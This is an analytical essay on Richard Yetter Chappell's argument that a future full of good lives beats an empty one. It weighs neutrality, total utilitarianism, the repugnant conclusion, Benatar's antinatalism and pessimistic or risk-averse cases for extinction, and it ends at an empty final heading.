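# Richard Yetter Chappell's "Don't Valorize the Void" and the value of an empty future

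## What the essay claims and what it opposes

"Don't Valorize the Void" is an essay by Richard Yetter Chappell, published on the blog Good Thoughts. The void is a world or future with no sentient beings in it, which Chappell also calls a barren rock. He argues that a future full of good lives is better than an empty one, because good lives have positive value and the void has none. He therefore rejects both the view that an empty future is ideal and the view that it is a matter of indifference. The question belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

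According to the author's note to his *Why Philosophy?*, Chappell teaches philosophy at the University of Miami, wrote *Parfit's Ethics* and is lead editor of an online textbook on utilitarianism. He started Good Thoughts in May 2022, after eighteen years of blogging elsewhere. Many of his posts there defend utilitarian ethics against what he regards as caricatures.

The essay came out no later than the spring of 2025, since Chappell refers back to it in another post, *Don't Void Your Pets*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 May of that year. There, Chappell (2025) describes the essay as a warning against a "nihilism-adjacent philosophical pathology" in which people dwell on moral negatives, neglect positive value, and end up treating non-existence as a kind of moral ideal. The thesis as given above rests on that description and on a critic's summary in the Center for Reducing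 Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*.

According to the Center's writers, "Don't Valorize the Void" makes two demands of any adequate moral framework. The framework must recognise positive goods as well as bads, and it must rank utopia, a populated future whose lives are very good for those who live them, clearly above the void. In the Center's paraphrase, Chappell wants this to be "table stakes", a minimum that a theory must meet to be taken seriously. On his view, a philosopher who deduces from an attractive principle that the void is just as good as utopia has found a reason to give up the principle.

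The essay also holds that a good world doesn't have to be spotless. One passage, which the commenter Henry Stanley quoted in the discussion of the pets post, concerns Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*. The happiness of Le Guin's city depends on the misery of one child in a basement, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Chappell calls Omelas a very good place and thinks it deeply irrational to condemn it. He argues from behind a veil of ignorance, where you choose a society without knowing who in it you will be. If Omelas had, say, 100,000 inhabitants, you would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the child and would otherwise have a wonderful life. Chappell thinks this gamble is prudent.

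What the gamble shows depends on the alternative to Omelas. Most cities of that size have more than one miserable child, so even someone who cared only about suffering would prefer Omelas to them. If the alternative is the void, the bet appeals only to someone who already thinks a wonderful life is worth some risk when the other option is no life at all, which is the point in dispute. Stanley objected that not everyone behind the veil would take the bet, and that Le Guin would hardly have written the story if condemning Omelas were so plainly irrational. Chappell replied to the point about Le Guin that people differ enormously in how well they spot irrationality, and that a popular story can rest on a moral mistake just as it can on a mathematical one. That seems right, but he didn't address the people who would refuse the bet.

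### Value, reasons and totals

Positive value is goodness that counts in its own right, not merely as the absence or relief of something bad. Suppose a woman who is not bored, lonely or in pain hears a friend play the cello beautifully. If positive value exists, her evening has made the world better. Without it, the music could only have helped her by easing some discomfort, and since she had none, the world is no better for it. Minimalist views deny that positive value exists, and hold that a world can be no better than one with nothing bad in it. The Center identifies views of this kind as the essay's precise targets.

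Neutrality is a view about adding people. Suppose a couple could have a child who would be happy all her life, and nobody else would be better or worse off. According to neutrality, having her would make the world neither better nor worse. Someone can accept this and still believe in positive value, by holding that happiness is good for whoever exists but that creating a new happy person doesn't make the world better.

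The procreation asymmetry is primarily about reasons for acting, not about which world is better. One couple knows that any child they conceived now would live briefly and in agony, and another knows that their child would flourish. According to the asymmetry, the prospect of agony gives the first couple a reason not to conceive, but the prospect of a flourishing life gives the second couple no reason to conceive. This seems to count what is bad in a possible life but not what is good, though many people find it natural.

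Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Ten people with a wellbeing of 10 each make 100, and thirty people with 4 each make 120, so on this view the larger world is better even though its people have worse lives. The void's sum is zero, so any world with a positive sum is better than the void. The Center describes Chappell as sympathetic to total utilitarianism, but the essay's claim is much weaker and does not depend on it. Someone can deny that thirty middling lives are better than ten excellent ones and still think that ten excellent lives are better than none.

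In "Don't Valorize the Void", Chappell rejects both the view that an empty future is the best possible outcome, or at least one that nothing could improve on, and the view that it is as good as any other, so that it doesn't matter morally whether the future is empty or full. He does not object to the weaker claim that an empty future is better than one of misery. In *The Gift of Life*, a later post against antinatalism (the view that it is wrong, or always regrettable, to bring new people into existence), he calls it morally bad to deliberately create a life of pure misery. By that reasoning, an empty planet is preferable to one where every life is wretched.

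These attitudes are easy to confuse, because a pessimist who expects a terrible future can sound like someone who admires the void. For example, Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, raises doubts about the value of the Earth's continued existence because of the suffering on it. A reader could share all of those doubts and still rank utopia far above a barren rock.

### The diagnosis

Chappell argues that the void appeals to its admirers because they count bads and leave out goods. If only bads count, a life scores zero at best, and every actual life scores below zero because it includes illnesses and disappointments, however much joy it also contains. An empty world scores zero, so it ranks above any populated world we could realistically expect, even though it contains nothing good. The same reasoning applies if the bads are rights violations rather than suffering, since a world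 without right-holders has no violations.

Chappell attributes this reasoning to ordinary psychology. Aversion to loss, risk and blame comes easily to us, and he thinks it takes effort to give positive opportunities their due. Under the pets post, the commenter RyanCarey offered a complementary account, in which morality works partly as a system of rules that set the limits of acceptable behaviour and assign blame, much as the law leaves people free so long as they do no harm. RyanCarey thought a bias towards harms may be sensible in such rules of thumb, but that people go wrong when they apply it to what is good or bad in itself and conclude that non-existence is an ideal. Chappell agreed, and said he hoped to pursue the theme in his next book, where he would treat risk aversion, and constraints on what one may do for the sake of a good outcome, as further examples of useful heuristics that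 philosophers turn into first principles.

The appeal to loss aversion explains a mistake, so it works only if people have made one. Some people may never have thought about the goods, and reminding them could be enough to change their minds. But a philosopher who has thought carefully about happiness and concluded that it is only ever the relief of some craving has not overlooked anything. Chappell may still be right to disagree with that philosopher, but he will need an argument about happiness rather than an account of loss aversion.

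### The case of pets

*Don't Void Your Pets* applies the diagnosis to pet-keeping. The legal scholars Gary Francione and Anna Charlton argue that domestication violates animals' rights no matter how well people treat them. They say we should care for the domesticated animals that now exist but bring no more into existence, and that a more just world would have no pets or farm animals. Chappell takes them to assume that these violations matter so much that we should prefer such animals never to exist, however good their lives might be. He also discusses Richard Healey, who argues that owners hold illegitimate power over their pets. Healey thinks that coercion needs a justification, and that owners systematically set back an animal's interest in controlling its own body, actions and surroundings, as when they keep a dog on a lead, in a kennel, or tied to a lamppost.

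Chappell replies that a life can be worth living despite a few minutes at a lamppost. He thinks domesticated life is clearly good overall, and the best life realistically available to many animals. If both are true, those facts alone justify owners' power over their animals, which he prefers to call guardianship. He infers that a theory of rights is mistaken if it posits a right that runs against its holder's interests. For example, we have no right against being exposed to oxygen without our consent. Likewise, it is no kindness to a possible happy dog to argue that it should never exist.

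The pets case fits the essay's title loosely. The world Francione and Charlton want would still have people and wild animals in it, and they could grant that a spaniel's life is full of positive value while holding that creating the spaniel is unjust. But the pets case shares a pattern of reasoning with the larger case, in which a moral negative settles whether a creature should exist, however good its life would be.

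Commenters on the forum copy of the post criticized Chappell's example of happy pets. JoA objected to his phrase about cases where there is "no trade-off" with the interests of others, because breeders often keep animals in poor conditions, owners mistreat and abandon them, and the industry that supplies happy pets also produces strays and the short, miserable lives of the puppy mills. JoA doubted that any example as broad as the existence of pets could be free of trade-offs, if only because people could spend the resources elsewhere. Stanley questioned whether the pets themselves do well, citing neutering, boredom, confinement and health problems that come from breeding. He suspected that rabbits have bad lives on balance and that cats and dogs fare better. He also saw a gap in Chappell's argument that he would much rather be reborn as a well-kept pet than as a starving stray. Stanley shared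 that preference but said he would probably rather not exist than be either.

Chappell answered that he had been arguing against the view that pets ought not to exist even if their lives are good, not the view that their lives are bad on balance. Beneficentrism, his name for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important, does not imply anything about how well the average rabbit lives. He had also said in a postscript that whether pets do more harm to others than their own lives are worth is a separate question. He gave the example of meat-eating pets, and suggested that owners offset the meat rather than that everyone give up pets.

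This works as a defence of the principle. The victims of puppy mills matter as much on Chappell's view as on anyone else's, and Francione and Charlton would object to pets even in a world without puppy mills. But Chappell also stated flatly in the post that domesticated life is clearly good overall. That is an empirical claim, and he did not respond to the reasons commenters gave for doubting it.

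Chappell accepts far-reaching implications of the principle. When Vasco Grilo asked whether he would support farming animals whose lives were good enough, leaving aside the effects on wild animals, Chappell said yes in principle, though he worried that accepting such farms might make it harder for people to take animals' interests seriously. He added that, by the same logic, there is no intrinsic objection to humanely farming extra humans for their organs. He thinks utilitarians can still endorse our horror at the idea because it helps protect people from gross mistreatment elsewhere. Readers who think such farming would wrong the people farmed, whatever its side effects, will see this implication as evidence against his view.

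The other complaint was about tone. JoA found the post uncharitable to minimalist views and did not expect to see a philosophical position called a pathology on the forum "with no further justification". Stanley thought the word probably broke the forum's norms, and thought it circular to recommend a theory for having "sensible" implications. Chappell stood by the word. He wrote that people deserve respect in discussion but not every view does, and that it must be possible to say frankly that a view is harmful. On circularity, he rightly replied that testing a theory by the plausibility of its implications is normal philosophical method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Stanley worried that views once unthinkable have later won acceptance, but that is more a reason to use the method cautiously than to abandon it.

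Still, the method works only for readers who find the implication plausible. When Stanley said that he and Chappell each had their own intuitions and that appealing to them did not advance the discussion, Chappell agreed and said Stanley was not the post's target audience. He wrote that a reader who rejects a post's starting assumptions can argue against them or move on.

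## The argument that utopia is better than a barren rock

Chappell makes the argument most explicitly in an Effective Altruism Forum thread about whether creating happy people matters morally. Tobias, who started the thread, cared about making people happy but not about making more happy people, and asked what he was missing. Chappell answered with a passage from *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the online textbook on utilitarianism. In it, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) write that an abundance of flourishing lives is what most obviously makes a universe good, and ask, "How could that not be better than a barren rock?" They add that a view which denies this is arguably too nihilistic to take seriously.

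Their targets are person-affecting views, on which we have no reason to add happy people to the world except for the good it would do others. These views are attempts to make neutrality precise. When a commenter named Michael complained that the passage offered a rhetorical question in place of an argument, Chappell spelled the argument out:

1. Utopia is better than a barren rock.
2. Person-affecting views of the sort under discussion imply otherwise.
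3. Therefore, those views are false.

The argument is valid, since a theory that implies something false is itself false. It works as a counterexample to neutrality. For example, someone who believes that we must never lie may not have thought about a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Once they do, they have to give up either the principle or their conviction that they should lie to the murderer. Most people give up the principle, though Kant kept it. In *The Gift of Life*, Chappell quotes the philosophers' saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens, meaning that anyone who rejects a valid argument's conclusion can reject one of its premises. A reader who is sure of neutrality can therefore conclude that utopia is no better than a barren rock.

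Chappell accepts this. He wrote that a counterexample can persuade only people who hadn't noticed the implication and who find it unacceptable when they do. Tobias wasn't one of them, because he didn't find it obvious that a world with experiences is better than a world without any.

Many people may be of the kind Chappell hopes to reach. Caviola and colleagues (2022), in *Population Ethical Intuitions*, asked people what mix of happy and unhappy people would make a population's existence better than its non-existence. On average, respondents wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one, a ratio that utopia easily exceeds. But in a pilot study, the same team asked 101 people to rate creating a single person from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). On average, they rated creating a happy person 4.4, barely above the midpoint, and creating an unhappy person 1.4. If the same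 people hold both opinions, they are close to neutral about one new happy life but not about a whole world of them, and the counterexample should trouble them.

### Neutrality in numbers

If the void scores 0 and utopia contains one billion people with a wellbeing of +100 each, total utilitarianism ranks utopia higher by 100 billion. Neutrality does not rank it higher, because everyone in utopia is an added person and, on this view, adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse.

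"Neither better nor worse" cannot mean "exactly as good", though that is the simplest reading. Suppose a couple could have a daughter whose life would go either fairly well, at +10, or much better, at +50. If having her at either level is exactly as good as not having her, then the two lives are equally good. Yet she would be far better off at +50. Jan Narveson's slogan for neutrality is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people, and nobody who accepts the first half can be indifferent between her two lives.

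Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill make a similar point with two worlds that contain different people, and say that we should clearly prefer the world with the better lives. The daughter's case is harder for a defender of neutrality. In the case of the two worlds, the defender might reply that nobody in the worse world would have been better off in the other.

One way to avoid the problem is to let the ranking depend on which options are available, as in a view sketched by a commenter in the thread. On this view, if the couple can only choose between +10 and no daughter, the two are equally good, but if +50 is also possible, +10 is worse than no daughter. The *Population Ethics* chapter lists this dependence as a defect, since an option nobody takes seems irrelevant to how the other two compare.

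Another way out is to hold that a happy life and no life are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang developed this idea, which seems to fit some choices between careers, such as music and medicine. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in medicine would make it the better choice, and often it doesn't. In the same way, the daughter's life at +50 can be better than her life at +10 while each is on a par with her never existing.

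Chappell and his co-authors develop this view for their opponents using a notion they call value blur, adapted from Johan Gustafsson. On this picture, a life's value has two dimensions, how good or bad it is and how blurry. Without blur, any life above zero improves the world. With moderate blur, a life must be clearly good to improve the world. With infinite blur, no happy life improves the world, however wonderful. Defenders of neutrality want this last result, but they still have to explain why the blur doesn't also apply to miserable lives, which would mean that creating them isn't plainly bad. Michael doubted that any ethicist holds this view and would have preferred a discussion of the asymmetric views that philosophers have defended in print.

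Treating good lives as on a par with nothing, rather than as worth exactly zero, helps with one problem. Suppose utopia also contains 1,000 people with a rare disease that makes their lives not worth living, at −100 each. If bad lives count in full and good ones count as exactly zero, this world scores −100,000 and ranks below the void. With parity, the void is no longer better. But utopia isn't better than the void either, even without the disease, so the second line of Chappell's argument holds on both readings of neutrality. He and his co-authors think that "on a par" is also the wrong verdict, and that good enough lives must count as improvements.

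### World Z

Neutrality is appealing partly because its best-known rival, total utilitarianism, has problems. Chappell's post *Puzzles for Everyone* responds to the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. According to Chappell, Setiya gave readers a false choice between the two views and dismissed total utilitarianism because it implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any world, however wonderful, there is a better world Z in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Utopia's total is 100 billion, so total utilitarianism implies that a world Z with 200 billion people at +1 each is twice as good.

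The conclusion is hard to avoid even without total utilitarianism. If one billion people exist at +100, adding another billion at +80 without harming anyone doesn't seem to make things worse. Moving everyone to +91 then raises the total from 180 to 182 billion and removes the inequality, which looks like an improvement. So two billion people at +91 seem better than one billion at +100, and repeating the steps leads down to world Z. A defender of neutrality can block the argument at the first step. If the larger population is on a par with the original one, an improvement to the larger population needn't be better than the original.

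In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell asks for a theory on which utopia is better than both world Z and a barren rock, so he is not defending the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies only that utopia is better than the barren rock. He argues that neutrality implies neither verdict. If both populations lie in the future, everyone in them is an added person, so a defender of neutrality can only call utopia and world Z on a par. (If the people of utopia already existed and stood to lose from a change to world Z, she could object for their sake.) The table adds two other kinds of theory.

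| Theory | Utopia compared with world Z | Utopia compared with the void |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Worse, if Z is large enough | Better |
| Neutrality | On a par | On a par |
| Critical range | On a par, if Z is large enough | Better |
| Variable value | Better | Better |

Critical range theories involve moderate blur. Suppose that adding a life with welfare between 0 and +20 makes the world neither better nor worse. Each life in utopia is above this range and so makes the world better. The lives in Z fall within the range, and there are so many of these blurry lives that Z is on a par with utopia.

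On variable value theories, each extra happy life adds less value than the one before. For example, a world's value might be its average wellbeing multiplied by a factor that rises with population but never exceeds 10 billion. If the factor for utopia's one billion people is 0.9 billion, utopia is worth 90 billion, while world Z is worth less than 10 billion however many people it has. Chappell is hopeful that a theory of this kind, or possibly perfectionism, which gives special weight to excellence, can support both verdicts.

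But variable value theories have problems of their own. If they treat misery like happiness, they can favour adding miserable people to a large population merely because the newcomers are less miserable than average. If they discount only happiness, then a world with one miserable person for every billion happy ones becomes bad overall once it is large enough, and so worse than the void. Chappell and his co-authors say that these problems are hard to escape. In *Puzzles for Everyone* he describes himself as hopeful about avoiding the repugnant conclusion but far from confident. His argument about the barren rock doesn't depend on solving these problems, because he takes its premise from the case itself rather than from any of these theories.

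Chappell also warns in that post that when every view has drawbacks, you can't refute one just by pointing to a drawback, and must show that some alternative is better. His three-line argument appears to make this mistake. He could answer that he has pointed to alternatives, and that he finds what neutrality implies about the barren rock far more repugnant than the repugnant conclusion. That is a reasonable position, but it makes the argument a comparison of drawbacks, which doesn't support a conclusion as strong as "those views are false."

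### A party in exchange for the future

In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell also says that neutrality would let a good enough party for the people now alive more than compensate for extinction, even though everyone who would have come later would never exist. He suggests that readers who like the sound of the party imagine that Cleopatra made that choice millennia ago.

Suppose the party is worth +1 to those alive, and ending the species does not make them worse off. If new lives count for exactly zero, the party without a future is worth +1 and utopia without the party is worth 0, so the party is better. This version of neutrality already failed in the daughter's case.

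If new lives are on a par with nothing, the conclusion does not follow so easily. The party with no future is better than no party and no future, which is on a par with no party and a future utopia. But this doesn't make the party with no future better than utopia, just as a pay rise improves the medical career without making it better than the musical one. If the blur is infinite, no party, however good, can make the option with no future better than utopia.

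Still, a defender of neutrality who takes this route can't say that giving up utopia for the party would make things worse. They must also accept that breaking a stranger's leg doesn't make the outcome worse if a happy child is born as a result, because that outcome is on a par with one in which neither happened. *Population Ethics* includes this among the typical problems of person-affecting views, some of which make any two outcomes incomparable if the number of people differs even slightly.

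Chappell's case also makes the large assumption that extinction does the living no harm. A commenter pointed out that people plant trees, do science and build institutions partly because they expect civilization to continue. Neutrality allows us to create new people for the sake of existing people who want humanity to go on, so it straightforwardly favours an empty future only if nobody alive wants that. Chappell replied that the party might be enough to change their minds. The case still works as a test of principle, since he can stipulate whatever preferences he likes, but it then gives little evidence of what a defender of neutrality would choose in ordinary circumstances.

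The same commenter thought the Cleopatra example misleads us. When we imagine her preventing our existence, we imagine losing our lives, because we can hardly picture never having existed in any other way. But if she had done it, nobody would have been there to lose anything. Chappell answered that he was appealing to people's gladness at having come into existence, not to their wish to go on living. The commenter replied that a person can be glad to exist without thinking it important that such people exist, much as an introvert can be glad of her introversion without wanting the world to contain more introverts. Gladness is good evidence that a life is good for the person who has it, but the Cleopatra example doesn't show that such lives make the world better.

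Chappell also compares adding people to a population with adding time to a life, which doesn't require imagining our own non-existence. Applying neutrality to times within a life would imply that early death is harmless and that forty more happy years are on a par with dying now, which nobody believes. Yet quantity and quality conflict within a life too, since an immensely long series of barely pleasant moments could add up to more wellbeing than a century in utopia. We need a way other than neutrality to avoid preferring the drab life, and Chappell suggests using the same solution for populations.

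A defender of neutrality can answer that a woman of forty already exists and would be better off with more good years, whereas a possible person who never exists misses nothing. This difference seems real, and it allows the defender to remain neutral about new people. But it doesn't affect Chappell's more modest point that neutrality is no general solution to conflicts between quantity and quality.

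### Objections to the premise

Michael first objected that Chappell had assumed what he needed to prove. Chappell replied that the argument begs the question no more than any other counterexample does, and Michael accepted this and edited his comment. They were right to settle it there, because a reader can accept the premise, which compares two worlds, before she has any opinion about the family of theories in the conclusion.

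The word "nihilistic" drew more objections. Michael thought it unfair to people who prioritize suffering and the badly off, whom he considered if anything more humane than their critics. (The passage Chappell quoted in the thread refers to "humane values", while the chapter now has "humanistic values".) Another commenter noted that moral progress often means ceasing to care about something, and that an old-fashioned racist could call modern people nihilists about racial loyalty. Chappell explained that a full-blown nihilist thinks nothing has value, whereas the view he was addressing holds that nothing has positive value, which he finds nihilistic to a lesser degree. This is an accurate description of minimalist views, but not of the views of everyone who accepts neutrality.

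Michael also accused the textbook of a double standard. The textbook gives three reasons to distrust our horror at world Z: we can't grasp huge numbers, we forget that a life barely worth living is still worth living, and we picture ourselves living in one of the two worlds and selfishly prefer the better life. It gives no such reasons to distrust the intuition about the barren rock. He added that the third reason would also undermine the textbook's veil of ignorance argument for utilitarianism, which asks us to imagine ourselves in the population. Chappell replied that a textbook may have a point of view, and another commenter said that nearly every major work of analytic ethics in the past century would fail Michael's standard.

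That defends the textbook against the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't show that the intuition behind its argument is reliable. The first two reasons have little force against that intuition. The comparison with a barren rock needs only ten very happy people on an otherwise lifeless planet, and their lives are far better than barely worth living. The worry about picturing ourselves there still applies, especially to the Cleopatra example.

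The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* offers a further debunking explanation. In the 2017 paper it responds to, Chappell relies on a premise he calls Awesome Lives, that it is intrinsically good for lives of very high quality to come into existence. The reply suggests that this sounds plausible because we fail to set aside what such people would do for others. If we imagined lives spent in isolation inside a simulation, many of us might find the premise less attractive.

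This is a good explanation of why one more happy child seems to improve our world. It explains less well why utopia as a whole seems better than a barren rock, since utopia has no outsiders to benefit. Chappell's paper also has an example that rules out such benefits. Eating a particular apple would prevent a colony of flourishing people from appearing in a distant realm that nobody else can reach, and he thinks you clearly have reason not to eat it. Readers who agree can't be relying on what the colonists would do for us, though they may still be thinking of what the colonists would do for one another.

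Tobias found it hard to find good arguments against being indifferent to making happy people. Chappell asked whether he could find a good argument against full-blown nihilism, which we can also oppose only by pointing to convictions we hold more firmly. Tobias had given two reasons for doubt: nobody suffers from the absence of experience, and an empty world guarantees no horrible suffering. Chappell thought the first presupposed that only suffering matters, but he granted that the second counts in the barren rock's favour.

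Chappell also challenges people who are indifferent to future happy lives. When a commenter on *Puzzles for Everyone* claimed to be unable to do moral calculations for people who don't exist, Chappell answered that, by that reasoning, the commenter would give him a lollipop even if doing so created many miserable lives. The commenter agreed that creating miserable lives is bad but still thought that creating happy ones is neutral, and Chappell said that treating the two differently needs an argument.

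Chappell also poses a dilemma. Either future good lives don't make the world better, which he finds implausibly nihilistic, or they do, and then it is odd to deny that we have any reason to prefer the better world. The first half repeats the disputed premise. The second half is more useful because it applies to people who grant that utopia is better and accept the procreation asymmetry only as a claim about our reasons.

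Chappell admits that he has nothing more to offer someone who rejects the premise itself. He calls this a dialectical impasse, and says he could no more argue with such a person than with someone who insisted that pain was intrinsically good. But almost nobody thinks that pain is good, while many people have thought carefully about neutrality and still accept it. Chappell replied to a similar point that the number of people who take a view seriously has no bearing on whether it deserves to be taken seriously. Popularity doesn't make a view true, but when careful people don't share an intuition, that is some reason to hold it less confidently, especially when the argument rests on little else.

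## How far the argument reaches antinatalism and human extinction

The claim that utopia is better than the void does not by itself imply that human extinction would be bad. You also need to think that humanity's actual future is likely to be good enough, and that it is a loss if good lives never come about. Roger Crisp doubts that the future will be good enough. The philosopher David Benatar denies that the absence of those lives is a loss, as do many people who think extinction would be bad only because of its effects on those alive at the time.

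Chappell argues against Benatar by name in *The Gift of Life*, which also appears on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Against Anti-natalism*. "Don't Valorize the Void" is aimed at minimalist views, and the Center for Reducing Suffering names Teo Ajantaival and Lukas Gloor among those who have developed them. Crisp is a less obvious target because he does not deny that happiness has positive value. People who are neutral about adding happy lives are also less obvious targets because they needn't deny it either, though the essay does reject the view that it doesn't matter whether the future is full or empty.

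### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a net harm. He compares a world where a person exists with one where that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar's asymmetry concerns the case in which a person never exists. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing is better with respect to pain, and existing is no better with respect to pleasure, because a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. Never existing is therefore better than any life that contains some pain, however much pleasure that life also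 contains.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, illustrates this with a man called Csaba, whose life has a period of pure bliss, valued at +5, followed by a period with mild suffering, valued at −1. By Benatar's reasoning, it would have been better for Csaba never to have been born, even if the bliss were worth +5,000. The same reasoning applies to any life that contains pain, while Benatar says we should be indifferent between a painless life and no life. Since every real life includes some pain, he concludes that it would be better if there were no more people, or indeed no more conscious life.

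Chappell answers with an example set on a sunny playground. A girl falls, scratches her knee and cries, but is soon up again and grinning. On a nearby bench, a couple are deciding whether to have children. The man sees the fall and gasps that this settles it and they must not. Chappell expects us to be as baffled as the man's partner, because the scratched knee is such a small part of what is going on. He argues that life can be good overall despite its pains, and that we should be glad when it is.

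The appeal to children's happiness works against anyone who has overlooked that happiness, but Benatar already counts pleasure as good for a child who exists. He can agree that the children are happy and still say that nobody would have missed that happiness if they had never existed.

Chappell's better reply to that is a parody. He imagines someone who thinks that only benefits matter, and who sees no reason against creating a child who would suffer without pause, because if the child never exists, nobody benefits from the avoided suffering. Nearly everyone would reject this. We think it better not to create the child, even though there is nobody for whom it is better. Chappell infers that the absence of a happy life can likewise make things worse without being worse for anybody. He calls a miserable life an existential harm to the person who has it and a happy life an existential benefit,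 and he sees no principled reason to recognise one but not the other.

Mogensen explains that Benatar defends the asymmetry partly by arguing that it accounts for other things people believe, such as the procreation asymmetry. Chappell explains some of these beliefs differently. He compares having a child to giving a kidney to a dialysis patient, which would do a lot of good but isn't obligatory, because our bodies aren't public resources. Having a child can likewise be generous but optional. This explains well enough why nobody has a duty to bear children, but not why many people see no reason at all to create happy lives, and might still see none if artificial wombs made it effortless. Chappell has to say that those people are mistaken.

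Mogensen's own objection is more damaging, since it starts from something Benatar accepts. Suppose Csaba could instead have had a life with mild pleasure (+1) in both periods and no pain. Benatar is indifferent between that life and never existing. But Csaba would surely be better off with the bliss followed by the mild suffering. If the bland life is no worse than never existing, and the blissful life is better than the bland one, then the blissful life can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, it seems Benatar would have to deny that some pain at one time is ever worth accepting for greater happiness at another.

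Mogensen traces the error to the assumption that adding something bad to something neutral must produce something bad. But his objection supports a weaker conclusion than Chappell wants. If Benatar's indifference means that the bland life is exactly as good as no life, then the blissful life is better than no life. But Benatar could instead say that happy lives and no life are on a par, and the argument would then show only that existence needn't be worse than nonexistence.

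Other antinatalists object that parents gamble with a child's life without the child's consent. Chappell replies that paramedics who find an unconscious person bleeding don't wait for consent either. They presume that the patient will thank them later, and parents who are glad to exist can reasonably presume the same of their children. He adds that people who are unhappy to exist perhaps shouldn't take the risk. But the patient may die without treatment, whereas an antinatalist thinks that a child who is never conceived loses nothing, so the comparison will persuade only readers who already think that a missed life counts as a loss.

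One commenter on the forum was reluctant to support either antinatalism or encouraging births. Encouraging births could be an atrocity if people are often wrong about whether their lives are worth living, and antinatalism could forfeit an astronomical amount of value if it leads to extinction. The commenter instead proposed "min-natalism", which means keeping the population just large enough to avoid extinction and make progress in philosophy until we know more. Chappell answered that a large population leaves just as many options open because, unlike extinction, it can be reversed, and that aiming for the minimum risks undershooting it. The commenter replied that creating a miserable life may itself be an irreparable error, and that once people have settled distant planets, no later change of mind could reach all of them. Both points seem right, but on Chappell's view failing to create a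 happy life is just as irreparable, so keeping the population small while we learn more isn't a neutral choice.

### Pessimism about the future

Crisp imagines a huge asteroid that would remove any possibility of life on Earth, and is unsure whether someone who could deflect it should do so. He borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who thought that to judge an outcome you must imagine going through all the experiences in it. Crisp says he would not be eager to accept if God offered him the chance to live through every pain and pleasure that will occur if life continues.

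In his more radical argument, Crisp imagines a choice between ceasing to exist immediately and having an hour of torture by electric shock followed by a period of pleasure and other goods. He thinks it is not unreasonable to hold that no amount of good could counterbalance that hour. If that view is correct, he says, the best outcome would be to let the asteroid hit, because a continuing world will certainly contain such hours. He suspects that we resist this because we don't grasp what agony is like. Jacobo Timerman, whom the Argentine authorities tortured, found his pain impossible to convey, and during a remission the writer Harriet Martineau could not recall the pain of her tumour.

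This is good evidence that most of us underestimate extreme pain. It would justify giving such pain much more weight than we do, but it doesn't show that nothing could outweigh it. Crisp himself concludes only that extinction might be good, and that we should think about the question more.

Crisp can say all of this and agree with Chappell that utopia is better than the void, provided that nobody in utopia is tortured. They disagree about worlds that are wonderful for nearly everyone and agonising for a few. Crisp's asteroid destroys all life. If a pandemic instead killed every human and left the other animals, a great deal of agony would continue, and we couldn't tell from his argument whether the world had improved.

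Even someone who thinks that happiness can outweigh any agony may be unsure whether survival is better than extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival brings a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100. Survival is then worth 70 − 30 = +40. If the bad future would be worth −300 instead, survival is worth 70 − 90 = −20, and the good future would need a 75% chance for survival to be as good as extinction. Utopia is better than the void in both cases. Chappell's premise implies that the good future has positive value, but it doesn't establish how likely that future is or how bad the alternative would be.

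The answer also depends on how we should treat risk. According to the philosopher Lara Buchak, a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. One way to do this is to start with the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. With the original numbers, survival is then worth −100 + 200 × 0.7² = −2, slightly worse than extinction. Mogensen discusses a model by Richard Pettigrew in which even moderate caution of this kind favours extinction, although a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one.

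Mogensen objects that the model treats extinction as the safe option. Other animals would remain, and if artificial intelligence had caused the extinction, it might go on to shape our part of the universe in ways that are harder to predict than anything we would do. We also don't know how much happiness or misery there is elsewhere in the universe. Once he adds a rough allowance for this uncertainty, the cautious calculation again favours survival, even for people who are far more averse to risk than Pettigrew's argument requires. This is because the uncertainty about the universe as a whole is already so large that one species adds little to it. The allowance is a guess, though, and it seems odd that whether we should want humanity to survive might depend on the welfare of aliens.

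Our survival also has more immediate effects on animals. American farms raised nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007. If lives like theirs are worse than no life at all, they count heavily against a future in which we keep farming animals. Human activity also shrinks wild animal populations. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether those animals' lives are worth living, and Mogensen finds the evidence inconclusive.

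He also thinks that uncertainty about ethics makes the outlook gloomier. Suppose you find two theories equally likely, one on which any life above zero improves the world and another on which a life must reach +20 to do so. If you weight the theories by your confidence in them, you will act roughly as if the threshold were +10. No theory of this kind that he finds plausible puts the threshold below zero, so giving weight to several of them can only raise it. Even a reader who is fairly sure that Chappell is right should therefore value the future somewhat less than Chappell would.

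### Whether extinction is a loss only to the living

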